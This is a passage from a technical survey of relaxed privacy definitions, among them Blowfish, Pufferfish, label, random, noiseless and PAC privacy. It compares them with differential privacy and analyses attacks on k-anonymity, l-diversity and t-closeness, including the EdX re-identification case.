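Exact figures that are already public can link records in the same way. He and colleagues describe an attack that uses them. Suppose a town has published the exact number of people aged 1 or 2, the number aged 2 or 3, and so on up to 99 or 100. These 99 totals don't determine the number of people of each age, but one more exact count would determine all of them. The town now publishes all 100 counts with Laplace noise that has a standard deviation of 1.4. An attacker can estimate the number of one-year-olds in 100 ways:

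- directly, from the noisy count for age 1;
- by subtracting the noisy count for age 2 from the exact total for ages 1 and 2;
- by continuing along the chain of totals to each of the other noisy counts.

Averaging the 100 estimates reduces the error to 0.14, so rounding the average gives the exact number 99.96% of the time. That number and the totals then give every other count.

Blowfish lets the holder list such public totals as part of the policy. Two datasets are then neighbours only if both agree with the totals. In the example, adding a one-year-old means removing a two-year-old, adding a three-year-old and so on, so neighbouring datasets differ in every count. The sensitivity is 100, and the noise has a standard deviation of 141 at ε = 1. This much noise stops the attack, but it may make the counts worthless in a small town. The holder has to know every relevant total, including those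 published by others. Even then, finding the right amount of noise is computationally intractable in general, though He and colleagues give formulas for simpler sets of totals.

### Stating how the data came about

Pufferfish, an earlier framework by Kifer and Machanavajjhala that inspired Blowfish, also handles links that are only probable. The data holder specifies three things, as *Attribute Privacy* (2020) summarises them: a list of possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that attackers must not be able to tell apart, and a set of probability distributions that might have generated the data. A procedure M satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every such pair s and s′ and every distribution θ in the set,

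Pr[M(D) ∈ S | s, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D) ∈ S | s′, θ],

and the same holds with s and s′ swapped. Here the dataset D is random as well as the procedure, so the comparison includes everything that Alice's infection suggests about the other residents.

He and colleagues note that differential privacy is the special case in which everything in a person's record is secret and records are independent. The care home example shows how much the independence assumption matters. The table gives the Laplace noise needed at ε = 1 to hide whether Alice is infected.

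| Assumption about the infection | How much Alice's infection changes the count | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Residents catch it independently | 1 | 1.4 |
| Roommates always catch it together, in pairs | 2 | 2.8 |
| Everyone has it or nobody does | 50 | 71 |

The noise in the last row protects Alice but makes the count useless, as the no-free-lunch theorem predicts. If the holder assumes that only roommates infect each other, but the infection spreads to everyone, a published figure of 49 reveals her infection status despite the extra noise.

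*Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) proves that the additional loss of privacy is small if an attacker's beliefs are close to one of the listed distributions but don't exactly match it. The same paper introduced the first method that works for any choice of secrets and distributions, but according to *Attribute Privacy*, the computation will typically be infeasible. A faster method suits data in which readings far apart in time are only weakly related, such as minute-by-minute records of someone's physical activity.

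Pufferfish guarantees don't always compose, so two releases that each satisfy the definition may not be safe together. Blowfish guarantees do compose, and He and colleagues argue that a list of public totals is easier to write down than a set of probability distributions, citing anecdotal support from statisticians at the US Census Bureau. Pufferfish seems most useful for making assumptions explicit. Few data holders could say with confidence how their records depend on one another, and those who can may find that accounting for this dependence requires too much noise.

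### Hiding only the labels

In supervised machine learning, each training example has features, which the model uses to make a prediction, and a label, which is the correct answer. Developers sometimes need to hide only the label. Label differential privacy requires the usual inequality only for datasets that differ in one person's label. In Blowfish terms, a line joins two records if they match in everything except the label.

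Protecting only the labels can be much easier than satisfying full differential privacy. The developer can apply randomised response to the labels once and then train the model as usual. Training is then post-processing, so unlike in DP-SGD, the noise doesn't depend on the number of training steps or the size of the model. With two possible labels and ε = 1, each label has a 73% chance of staying correct. The errors are random, so a model can still learn the overall pattern from enough examples. With ten possible labels, the chance falls to 23% at ε = 1 and is 69% at ε = 3.

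The assumption that features need no protection is realistic when potential attackers already know them. An advertising company, for instance, knows which adverts it showed to whom, and the secret is whether each person then bought something from a shop. The assumption is unrealistic for most hospital data, where the features may include test results and prescriptions. Label differential privacy would allow the developer to publish all of a patient's features exactly, along with the fact that the patient is in the dataset.

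Hiding the label may also achieve little if the features predict it well. Suppose a model trained on other people predicts a disease correctly 95% of the time for people with Alice's features. Anyone who knows her features can then be 95% sure of her diagnosis without her label, and at ε = 1 a release that used her label could raise this to at most 98.1%. The guarantee holds because her own label added so little, but it doesn't keep her diagnosis secret. If one of the features is a prescription for a drug that doctors use only for that disease, the prescription reveals the diagnosis. The developer decides what counts as a feature, so the patient depends on the developer to notice such a feature.

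## Can one assume that attackers know less?

Most definitions that protect only certain facts still protect them against an attacker who knows everyone else's record. A data holder can instead protect every fact but assume that the attacker knows less. In ordinary differential privacy, the probabilities come only from the noise in the procedure. The definitions below also average over something else, such as which records are in the data or what the attacker is unsure about. This often reduces the noise needed, but a guarantee that holds on average can fail badly for particular people.

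### Protecting typical records

Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2011), in *Random Differential Privacy*, treat a dataset D as n independent random draws from a population. Replacing one record with another random draw gives a neighbouring dataset D′. A procedure M satisfies (ε, γ)-random differential privacy if, with probability at least 1 − γ over these draws,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(D) ∈ S] / Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε for every set S of outputs.

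Ordinary differential privacy requires this for every possible replacement, however unusual.

The difference matters most when most of a table's cells are empty. Ordinary differential privacy adds noise to the empty cells too, because someone could have been in them. Hall and colleagues leave empty cells at 0 and add noise only to the occupied ones. In one of their examples, 500 records fall into two of 25 cells. At ε = 1, the noise changes each count by 2 on average, so the total error is about 50 if all the cells get noise and about 4 if only the occupied ones do.

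The rule fails when one of the two swapped records is alone in its cell, because removing it turns a noisy count into an exact 0. A table with k cells and n records can hold at most k lone records, so the chance of swapping one is at most about 2k/n. Hall and colleagues therefore allow the rule only if 2k ≤ γn. With 25 cells and 500 records, γ must be at least 0.1.

This condition also limits how much the rule can improve accuracy. At ε = 1, the errors under ordinary differential privacy add up to about 2k, which is at most γn whenever the rule applies. A holder who insists on γ = 0.01 can therefore use the rule only on tables where those errors would total at most 1% of the number of people. The improvement can be large only if γ is large or ε is very small.

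The failures also affect the same people every time. Suppose 4% of a population has a rare disease, and a data holder publishes the full record of everyone who has it and nothing about anyone else. Two people drawn at random are both disease-free 92% of the time, and replacing one with the other doesn't change what is published. The procedure therefore satisfies random differential privacy at ε = 0 and γ = 0.08, although it exposes about 20 patients in a dataset of 500 people. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, δ instead limits the risk to each person separately, however unusual their record. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* points out that unequal protection raises ethical questions.

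Repeated releases weaken the guarantee quickly because their γ values add up, as do their ε values. Ten tables released at γ = 0.1 each have a total γ of 1, which provides no guarantee.

Hall and colleagues call their definition a "radical weakening" and present it as a way to explore the trade-off, not as a replacement for differential privacy. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows all the other records could immediately spot someone alone in a cell. They also extend the idea to other statistics by scaling the noise to the difference between typical records instead of the largest possible difference. For an average income, capping the incomes has much the same effect and keeps the full guarantee of differential privacy.

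### Using the attacker's uncertainty instead of noise

Noiseless privacy lets a holder publish exact results if the attacker is unsure enough about the records. In the referendum with ten million votes, suppose an attacker knows all but m of the votes and thinks each of the others, including Alice's, is equally likely to be Yes or No. The attacker subtracts the known votes from the published total and finds that s of the m unknown votes were Yes. For the attacker, the chance that Alice voted Yes is now s/m.

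If m is large, s/m is almost always close to one half. The table shows the highest value of s/m, ignoring outcomes with a total probability of less than one in a million, and the ε that would give the same upper bound.

| Unknown votes | Highest belief that Alice voted Yes | Equivalent ε |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50.8% | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 52.5% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| 100 | 75% | 1.1 |

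With 100,000 unknown votes, the exact result protects Alice better than most differentially private releases would. But the calculation depends on the votes being independent and evenly split. If each of 1,000 unknown voters had a 0.2% chance of voting No, there would be a 13.5% chance that none of them did, and the exact total would then prove how everyone voted. As with Pufferfish, a wrong assumption about where the data came from can invalidate the guarantee.

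*Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy* (2016) allows attackers to know some of the records, up to a set limit. It concedes that noiseless privacy is "completely unacceptable" against an attacker who knows all the others. Breutigam and Reischuk let the data holder add noise if the attacker's uncertainty doesn't give enough privacy, and they treat differential privacy as the extreme case in which the attacker knows every record but one.

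What attackers can do matters as well as what they know. Damien Desfontaines and colleagues, in the 2019 paper with the referendum example, distinguish passive attackers, who know part of the data, from active ones, who can also influence it. Suppose a website publishes how many people visited a page, but only if there were at least ten. A passive attacker can find out whether Alice visited only by luck, for instance by knowing that exactly nine other people did. An active attacker can create nine fake accounts and visit the page with each. If nobody else visits, the count then appears only if Alice did. Assuming that attackers are passive is therefore risky for any service that lets strangers open accounts.

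Repeated releases are the main weakness of noiseless privacy, because an attacker can subtract one exact answer from another, as with the insurer's counts of 416 and 417. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) limits the damage by dividing the records at random, so that different questions can draw on different people. Each answer is then less accurate because it uses fewer people. Suppose a holder splits 10,000 people into ten groups, answers one yes-or-no question from each group and multiplies the count by ten. If half the people would say Yes, each estimate is typically off by about 150. Differential privacy could answer all ten questions from the full data at a total ε of 1, with noise of about 14 per answer, and its guarantee would not depend on what the attacker knows.

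### Hiding who was selected

A data holder can create uncertainty deliberately by using only a random half of the records. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022), named after the "probably approximately correct" framework in learning theory, builds a privacy definition on this idea. The holder chooses what counts as a successful attack, such as guessing whether Alice's record was selected. The definition requires that no attacker can succeed with more than a stated probability, even with unlimited computing power and knowledge of everything except which records were selected and what noise was added.

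The attraction is that nobody has to analyse the procedure mathematically. The holder can treat it as a black box:

1. **Simulate.** Draw many random halves of the data, run the procedure on each and record the outputs.
2. **Measure.** Calculate the variance of the outputs in each direction, λ₁, λ₂ and so on.
3. **Select.** Draw a new random half in secret and run the procedure on it.
4. **Add noise.** Add Gaussian noise whose variance in direction i is √λᵢ × (√λ₁ + √λ₂ + …) / 2B, and publish the result.

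The budget, B, limits how much the output reveals, on average, about who was selected, measured as the mutual information between the selection and the output. The limit is only as reliable as the simulation, so Xiao and Devadas also calculate how many simulation runs the data holder needs for a given level of confidence.

If an attacker would succeed with probability p before the release and q after it, then

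q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ B.

At B = 1, an attacker trying to pick the right record out of 100 equally likely ones can succeed at most 36% of the time. But the same budget doesn't limit guesses about whether Alice was selected, because the attacker starts at even odds and certainty requires a budget of only ln 2 (about 0.69).

Suppose a data holder has 10,000 incomes with a standard deviation of 40,000 and wants to publish the average. The averages of random halves have a standard deviation of 400. For a single number, the formula gives noise with standard deviation 400/√(2B), or about 2,800 at B = 0.01. An attacker guessing whether Alice was selected can then be right at most 57% of the time.

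Differential privacy needs less noise here. At ε = 0.28, which gives the same 57% ceiling, the average of all 10,000 incomes needs noise of about 500, even if incomes can reach 1,000,000. PAC privacy needs more because B covers everything the output reveals about the whole selection, and any one person's part in that is tiny. Xiao and Devadas acknowledge that their noise can be far greater than is needed to protect individuals.

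Their comparison seems to show the opposite. For the average of 60,000 small images, they report that PAC privacy needs 63 times less noise than differential privacy to keep the mutual information below 1. But a limit of 1 is too loose to restrict guesses about membership, while the differentially private noise they compare against is large enough to give an ε of about 0.03. If the holder spread the smaller amount of noise evenly over all the pixels, the release would also satisfy differential privacy, at ε ≈ 1.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and an attacker would guess correctly whether any one image was included less than about 57% of the time.

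PAC privacy is more useful for procedures whose sensitivity nobody can calculate. Xiao and Devadas trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, then added noise to its parameters, which lowered its accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%. They again used B = 1, so the result shows that the method is practical, but not that it protects any one person's membership.

Sridhar, Xiao and Devadas (2024) made the simulation faster and applied it to four standard algorithms, including random forests and k-means clustering. They found that stable algorithms, whose output varies little from one random half to another, need less noise. Some of the variation is artificial. For example, k-means may find the same clusters twice but list them in a different order. Putting them in a standard order avoids adding noise to hide that difference. Zhang and Vorobeychik prove in *Residual-PAC Privacy* that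 the formula is exact only if the outputs follow a bell curve, so the method can still add too much noise.

### A million predictions

Repeated releases were a problem for PAC privacy too. The early results assumed that the questions were fixed in advance, or that the data holder drew a new random selection for each answer. But users of an online model can choose each question after seeing the previous answers, and the model's training data stay the same.

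Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) handle this in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*. They prepare 128 random selections of the training data, with each record in exactly half of them, and train a model on each. One of these models is secretly the real one. After every answer, the system calculates what a fully informed attacker could now believe about which model that is, and adjusts the noise for the next answer accordingly. The total budget is then the sum of the budgets for the separate answers.

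On CIFAR-10, the image dataset with ten kinds of object, their system classified 87.8% of test images correctly. After a million answers, an attacker could guess whether a given image was in the real model's training data at most 51.1% of the time. A model trained on all the data without protection was right 97.4% of the time, while the best differentially private training they cite reached 72.3% at ε = 1, or 94.7% if it could also use public images. But DP-SGD protects a model that anyone can download and query without limit, whereas this system has to keep its models secret and eventually stop answering. (Its operators can use the protected answers to train a second model for unlimited use.)

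Accuracy barely changed when Zhu and colleagues cut the privacy budget per answer from 2⁻¹⁶ to 2⁻³². If all 128 models give an image the same label, the answer can't reveal which model is real, so the system adds no noise. If they disagree, the noise at these budgets is so large that the answer is close to a random pick among the labels they gave.

But this rule can reveal something about the training data. An attacker who asks about the same image several times can tell from varying answers that the models disagree. If they disagree because only the models trained on Alice's photo recognise it, the attacker can infer that the company holds her photo. This doesn't count as a leak under PAC privacy, which assumes the attacker already knows the full pool of records. The 51.1% limit applies only to whether the real model used her photo, so it isn't equivalent to differential privacy at ε = 0.04,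 although Zhu and colleagues give that figure for comparison.

The average wealth of the hundred Amazon employees who tested positive for COVID-19 shows the same problem. Suppose one of them has 100 billion dollars and the others have comparatively little. The average of a random half is about 2 billion if that half includes the billionaire and close to 0 if it doesn't, so at B = 0.01 the noise has a standard deviation of about 7 billion. Unlike random differential privacy, PAC privacy does add more noise when the data include unusual people, and readers can't tell whether the billionaire was in the selected half. But a published average of 9 billion, or of minus 5 billion, shows that the hundred included a billionaire, so readers can again guess who tested positive.

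Xiao and Devadas (2025) argue in *PAC Privacy and Black-Box Privatization* that the guarantee also covers attackers who know less than the definition assumes, because they can't do better than a fully informed one. This is true but not very reassuring for the people in the pool, since the fully informed attacker already knows their records. The guarantee is meaningful if the secret is whether someone was selected from the pool, but the data holder still needs some other protection to hide a person's diagnosis or presence in the pool.

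Developers have nevertheless begun to build on the idea. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) applies it to database queries, and *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) to text generation.

### Protecting only against reconstruction

Another approach keeps ordinary differential privacy but judges it by how well it protects against a harder attack, such as reconstructing Alice's scan. This requires the attacker to get many details right, whereas finding out whether the scan was in the training data only requires answering one yes-or-no question.

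In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) show that an attacker who knows every training record except one can often recover the missing record from an unprotected model. They give a formula for recovering it from simple models such as logistic regression. For neural networks, they train a second network that takes the model's parameters and outputs the missing record. They call a training procedure reconstruction-robust if the attacker has at most a stated probability of getting within a stated distance of the missing record.

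Pure differential privacy limits an attacker's chance of success. If a model had never seen Alice's record, the attacker could only guess blindly, with some small chance of success p. Her record can make any output at most e^ε times as likely, including the outputs that lead the attacker to the right answer, so the chance of success is at most e^ε × p. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so a one-in-a-million chance becomes at most 0.3%.

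The table gives the ceiling for four kinds of secret. It uses the belief formula for ε, which is slightly tighter than e^ε × p.

| What the attacker wants to guess | Blind guess | Ceiling at ε = 1 | Ceiling at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record with a million equally likely values | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.3% |
| A four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 0.03% | 23% |
| Which of 20 equally likely diagnoses Alice has | 5% | 12.5% | 99.4% |
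| Whether Alice is in the data | 50% | 73.1% | 99.97% |

A large ε can prevent attackers from reconstructing a complex record while giving almost no guarantee for a single fact in it. An attacker who already knows most of Alice's record only has to guess the rest, and may have a high chance of guessing it correctly even without the release. A data holder who chooses a large ε therefore has to estimate how much attackers know, which is unnecessary with a small ε.

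### The medical imaging study

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, tested how large ε could be before reconstruction became possible. They trained models with DP-SGD on three collections of medical images and considered three attackers, calculating upper limits on success for two of them. The worst-case attacker already has the target image and only has to match it to the model. The relaxed attacker doesn't have the image, but has a reconstruction method that either works perfectly or fails, and has to judge which happened.

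For the third, "realistic" attacker, the paper used an actual attack. A malicious server coordinates training across several hospitals and chooses a model design that makes each hospital's updates reveal that hospital's images. The server knows the size of the images but nothing about their content. The paper counted an image as reconstructed if its structural similarity to the original exceeded 80%.

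The table gives the results for 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. The model had to decide which lesions needed immediate treatment. A score of 0% means random predictions and 100% means perfect ones.

| ε | Model's score | Worst-case attacker | Relaxed attacker | Attack actually run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
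| 1 billion | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No protection | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pattern was similar for the other collections. On 131 liver scans, the model could barely find tumours at ε = 20, but at ε = 1 billion it did as well as an unprotected model. At strict privacy settings, models trained on the smaller collections lost far more accuracy than the model trained on the largest collection, which had over 1.3 million images.

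An ε of a billion gives no meaningful guarantee, but the noise added at that setting can still hide an image from an attacker who doesn't already have it. For the skin photographs, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 times the clipping limit. Suppose an update at that limit contains an image with 150,000 pixel values. A typical value is then 1/√150,000, or 0.0026, of the limit, so the noise is about eight times larger and can make the image unrecognisable. But someone who already has the image can check all 150,000 values together. The match then stands out from the noise by 50 standard deviations, so they can be certain that the image was in the training data.

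Better attacks might recover more, because the server in the study used no knowledge of what the images look like. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, and averaging blocks of 20 by 20 pixels would cut the noise in this example to less than half of a typical value, which might be enough to show a coarse outline. Ziller and colleagues warn that future attacks may do better and that their results don't justify an arbitrarily large ε. Their values of ε also apply to one image, so a patient with several images in the data has a weaker guarantee.

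In the 2026 experiments on synthetic tables, raising ε kept improving some membership attacks but not reconstruction attacks, which supports the distinction between the two.

Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is negligent to train models on sensitive data without any differential privacy. The accuracy figures support adding at least a little noise, since at the largest settings it reduced accuracy by almost nothing and stopped a known attack. But the evidence of protection at those settings is that this one attack failed, and a hospital would have to repeat the test as attacks improve.

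## How well do k-anonymity and its extensions protect records?

Unlike the relaxations described so far, k-anonymity sets a condition on the published table and doesn't require noise. Latanya Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed it in 1998 to stop attacks like the one that identified the governor of Massachusetts in "anonymised" medical data.

### A table of twelve patients

In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to publish twelve patients' records. The quasi-identifiers are ZIP code, age and nationality, and the confidential attribute is the patient's condition. To give every record the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others, the hospital can generalise a value, such as by replacing ZIP code 13053 with 130\*\*, or suppress it. It leaves the conditions unchanged. With k = 4, the published records fall into three groups of four.

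| ZIP code | Age | Nationality | Conditions of the four patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130\*\* | Under 30 | Suppressed | Heart disease (2), viral infection (2) |
| 1485\* | 40 or over | Suppressed | Cancer, heart disease, viral infection (2) |
| 130\*\* | 30 to 39 | Suppressed | Cancer (4) |

Suppose a neighbour saw an ambulance take Bob to this hospital, and knows that he is a 31-year-old American who lives in ZIP code 13053. Four records match, so the neighbour has only a 1/4 chance of picking Bob's. In general, k-anonymity is meant to limit this chance to at most 1/k. But all four patients have cancer, so the neighbour learns Bob's diagnosis without knowing which record is his.

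Background knowledge can have the same effect. Umeko, a 21-year-old Japanese patient, is in the youngest group, where everyone has either heart disease or a viral infection. Someone who knows that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people can be almost certain that she has the infection.

Groups like Bob's also occur by chance in large files. Machanavajjhala and colleagues consider 60,000 records in groups of five, with three possible diagnoses that are unrelated to the quasi-identifiers. If the diagnoses are equally common, everyone in about one group in 81 will have the same diagnosis, which exposes about 740 people.

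### Requiring variety within groups

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity as a remedy, which requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the confidential attribute. The simplest version requires only that ℓ of the values be different. According to Clifton and Tassa's *On Syntactic Anonymity and Differential Privacy*, data holders usually apply a stricter version, in which no value may make up more than 1/ℓ of a group.

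The hospital can meet this condition by grouping its younger patients differently. Four of them live in ZIP code 13053 and four in 13068, so the hospital can publish these codes in full and generalise all eight ages to "under 40". Each new group has one patient with heart disease, one with a viral infection and two with cancer. The table is now 3-diverse under the simple version and 2-diverse under the strict one, and the neighbour can conclude only that Bob has a 50% chance of cancer.

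But a diverse group can still reveal a lot about its members. Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, imagine a file of 10,000 test results for a virus, of which 1% are positive. A group that is half positive is as diverse as possible, yet anyone who knows a person is in it will raise their estimate of that person's chance of being positive from 1% to 50%. Even 2-diversity can be needlessly strict, because it forbids groups in which everyone tested negative, although few people would mind being known as negative. Every group needs at least one of the 100 positive results, so there can be at most 100 groups, averaging at least 100 people each.

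The sensitive values in a group can also differ but still reveal much about its members. If the diagnoses in a group are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, everyone in it has a stomach disease. Li and colleagues tested this on a census file by sorting its 14 occupations into three broad classes. Of 21 tables that satisfied a version of 2-diversity, 13 had at least one group whose members all belonged to the same class.

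They instead proposed t-closeness, which requires the distribution of the confidential attribute in each group to be within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. For a yes-or-no attribute, this is the difference between the proportion of yeses in the group and in the table. The half-positive group has a distance of 0.49, so t = 0.1 would rule it out.

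At t = 0.1, a group could still be 11% positive, an elevenfold increase in risk. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives the same distance for a rise from 1% to 11% as for one from 40% to 50%. *Publishing Microdata with a Robust Privacy Guarantee* (2012) therefore proposes limiting the relative increase.

A strict limit of either kind also hides patterns that researchers may want to study. If a disease mainly affects people over 70, a table with a small t can't show this clearly. Li and colleagues accept this loss because they regard a clear link between quasi-identifiers and a confidential attribute as a disclosure, whereas differential privacy permits such findings.

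None of these definitions protects Bob from someone who knows the conditions of the other three people in his group, because the hospital publishes the group's exact list of conditions. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez cite a result that a version of t-closeness based on ratios limits what attackers learn about the confidential attribute in the same way that differential privacy does. But the result assumes that the attacker initially knows only the attribute's overall distribution, which differential privacy does not assume.

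### Two hospitals, one patient

A second release can undo the protection even if the attacker knows nobody else's condition. In an example from Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, Alice is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and has recently visited two hospitals. Both publish anonymised records, one with k = 4 and the other with k = 6. Her employer knows about the visits and finds the group she belongs to in each table:

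- At one hospital, the conditions in her group are AIDS, heart disease and two viral infections.
- At the other, they are AIDS, flu, two cases of tuberculosis and two of cancer.

If she went to both for the same illness, it must be AIDS, the only condition on both lists. Requiring three different conditions per group would not have prevented this, since each group already has at least three.

Ganta and colleagues tested this intersection attack on two census datasets. They drew two samples from each, with 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately with k = 5, treating occupation as the secret. In the dataset with 14 occupation codes, the attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people and narrowed the possibilities to four or fewer for over 60%. In the dataset with 247 codes, the figures were about 60% and about 95%. Tables that also satisfied ℓ-diversity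 or t-closeness leaked less information, but still a considerable amount.

These figures assume that the attacker can always find the right group. For one method that replaces quasi-identifiers with group averages, a simple guess at the group was right about 70% of the time. The definitions were not designed for independent releases, and Ganta and colleagues don't call the result a flaw in them. But a hospital usually can't know what others will publish about its patients.

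Under differential privacy, the hospitals would not need to know about each other's releases, because the guarantee composes. If both published at ε = 1, an employer who initially thought there was a 10% chance that Alice had AIDS could become at most 45% sure of it.

### Undoing the generalisation

*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) showed that k-anonymized data may be unsafe even when *every* attribute is treated as a quasi-identifier. Defenders of k-anonymity can reply that many other attacks succeed only because the data holder misjudged which attributes outsiders know, but Cohen's attack, called downcoding, doesn't depend on that mistake. It also applies to ℓ-diversity and t-closeness, because both reduce to k-anonymity when every attribute is a quasi-identifier.

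Downcoding works if the data holder hides no more detail than k-anonymity requires. Cohen gives an example with four people, k = 2, and two attributes.

| Person | Old | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden | Hidden |
| 2 | Hidden | Hidden |
| 3 | Hidden | No |
| 4 | Hidden | No |

If persons 3 and 4 had both been old, or if neither had been, the data holder could have published that fact and their records would still have matched. So exactly one of them is old, and an attacker can replace the two matching records with two different ones. By the same reasoning, one of persons 1 and 2 is old and one is rich, and the attacker only has to work out whether the same person is both.

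Cohen proved that for some kinds of data, every method that generalises along a fixed hierarchy (such as city, country, continent) and hides no more than necessary is vulnerable to this attack. One proof uses records with many attributes that cluster around certain values. The attacker can almost always narrow down at least three eighths of the attributes in a fixed share of the records, however large the file is. The attacker must know how such data are generally distributed, but needs no facts about particular people. In a second, more contrived case, the attacker can recover every attribute of every record. Cohen does not establish how common vulnerable datasets are in practice.

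Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that downcoding only affects minimal generalisation, which they say is very rarely used because it is hard to compute. Practical software hides more than necessary and often combines generalisation with suppression, which they say can't be reversed. Other methods average the quasi-identifiers within each group.

They are probably right that few published files are at risk. Cohen lists seven free software packages and knows of none that guarantees minimality, and the proofs don't cover averaging. But the reasons they give are less convincing. Finding the best generalisation of a whole table is hard, but the attack only needs one that the data holder couldn't make more detailed without breaking k-anonymity, which Cohen notes is feasible to compute. Suppression doesn't necessarily help either. In the table of four people, the data holder suppressed the hidden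 values completely, and the attacker still recovered most of the information.

### The EdX students

The reply also doesn't cover Cohen's attack on a real dataset, which didn't use downcoding. Harvard and MIT had published the records of 476,532 students from EdX, their online course platform. Harvard professors with expertise in privacy and statistics oversaw the anonymisation. They chose k = 5 and required at least 2-diversity for final grades.

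The team applied k-anonymity separately to 17 sets of attributes. One set was the list of courses a student had enrolled in. Each of the others covered a single course and consisted of gender, year of birth, country, enrolment in that course and number of forum posts. The team considered all these attributes potentially public but didn't protect them in combination. Cohen found that the full combination was unique for 33,925 students, or 7.1%. Many students had not stated their gender or year of birth, so some of these records could also have belonged to someone else. Allowing for that, 9,125 students were still unique.

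The team had also overlooked course certificates, which people often list on LinkedIn. Cohen bought a one-month LinkedIn subscription for $119.95, searched for 135 students whose certificates, combined with at most one other attribute, made them unique in the dataset, and found three. The dataset showed that each had failed to complete at least one course. An ethics board told Cohen not to contact the students, so the matches are unconfirmed, but Cohen is 90–95% confident in them. Harvard and MIT replaced the file with a heavily redacted one.

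The attack succeeded for only three of 135 students, and what it revealed, an unfinished online course, is fairly harmless. However, it required little skill, and it worked because experts had misjudged what outsiders could find out, a judgement on which k-anonymity usually depends.

### Probabilistic k-anonymity

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez recommend probabilistic k-anonymity, a 2012 variant defined directly by the protection it is meant to provide. A published file satisfies it if, for any external dataset that identifies people, an attacker who knows that dataset, the file and the anonymisation method has at most a 1/k chance of correctly linking any person to their record.

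Records no longer need to look alike, so the hospital could instead shuffle the quasi-identifiers within each group. For the youngest group, the table would then list four exact combinations of ZIP code, age and nationality, each next to the condition of a randomly chosen member. Shuffling leaves the average and spread of ages unchanged. It doesn't protect Bob's diagnosis, because everyone in his original group has cancer, so Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez would add ℓ-diversity or t-closeness.

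The variant fixes a technical weakness. In the EdX file, 245 students were unique by their list of courses alone, although the team had made those lists 5-anonymous. Cohen suspects that the team broke 5-anonymity by later deleting other records. Under the variant's probabilistic definition, later changes made without the original data can't raise the risk above 1/k.

Downcoding is not a threat either, since any method that let an attacker exceed 1/k would violate the definition. But the data holder then has to show that no attacker can exceed 1/k, which depends on what attackers know. Suppose an external dataset lists people a cardiologist has found healthy, and Umeko is on the list. Two of the four patients in her group have heart disease, so the attacker can rule out their records and has a 1/2 chance of picking hers. The definition covers *any* external dataset, so shuffling the table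 with k = 4 doesn't satisfy it, and the hospital couldn't discover this from its own data.

Oganian and Domingo-Ferrer (2017) say in *Local synthesis for disclosure limitation that satisfies probabilistic k-anonymity criterion* that an advantage of probabilistic k-anonymity is that the data holder doesn't have to decide which attributes are quasi-identifiers. The definition doesn't require this decision, but a proof that shuffling satisfies it has to assume which attributes attackers know and that attackers have no other reason to prefer one match over another, whereas differential privacy needs neither assumption.

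The definition doesn't solve the two-hospital problem either, because it covers external datasets that identify people but not other anonymised releases. Alice's employer could still compare her two groups.

### How much accuracy it keeps

The main attraction of k-anonymity is that it can leave confidential attributes exact. If income is the confidential attribute, a k-anonymous file can list every income correctly, whereas differential privacy at ε = 1 would hide each one almost completely.

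This comparison isn't at equal levels of protection, however, because no value of k corresponds to a value of ε. A file with exact incomes doesn't satisfy differential privacy at any finite ε, since changing one person's income always changes the file. The two approaches also produce different kinds of error. Clifton and Tassa explain that a generalised value is a range that definitely contains the true value, while a noisy value is only probably close to it. They add that the usual accuracy measures don't even compare different k-anonymity methods well. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that k-anonymity can offer a better trade-off than differential privacy, but give no measurements.

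Oganian and Domingo-Ferrer measured accuracy for a method based on probabilistic k-anonymity. The method clusters similar records and replaces each cluster with synthetic ones. For numerical data, it exactly preserves averages and the covariances between attributes. On medical data, it did better than several other ways of masking or synthesising records, but the comparison did not include differential privacy.

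The extensions can remove much of the accuracy that k-anonymity keeps. In the census dataset with 247 occupation codes, Ganta and colleagues found that groups averaged 45 people at k = 10. Adding ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 5 raised the average to almost 450, and t-closeness with t = 0.4 raised it to almost 1,300. Everyone in a group has the same published quasi-identifiers, so larger groups need vaguer ages and birthplaces. Yet t = 0.4 is still a loose limit. If 1% of people in the dataset had a yes-or-no attribute, it would allow a group in which 41% had it.

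Li and colleagues had found that t-closeness removed much less detail on the other census dataset, where tables with t = 0.2 were almost as detailed as those with k-anonymity alone. They used a different algorithm, which may have produced coarse tables even without t-closeness.

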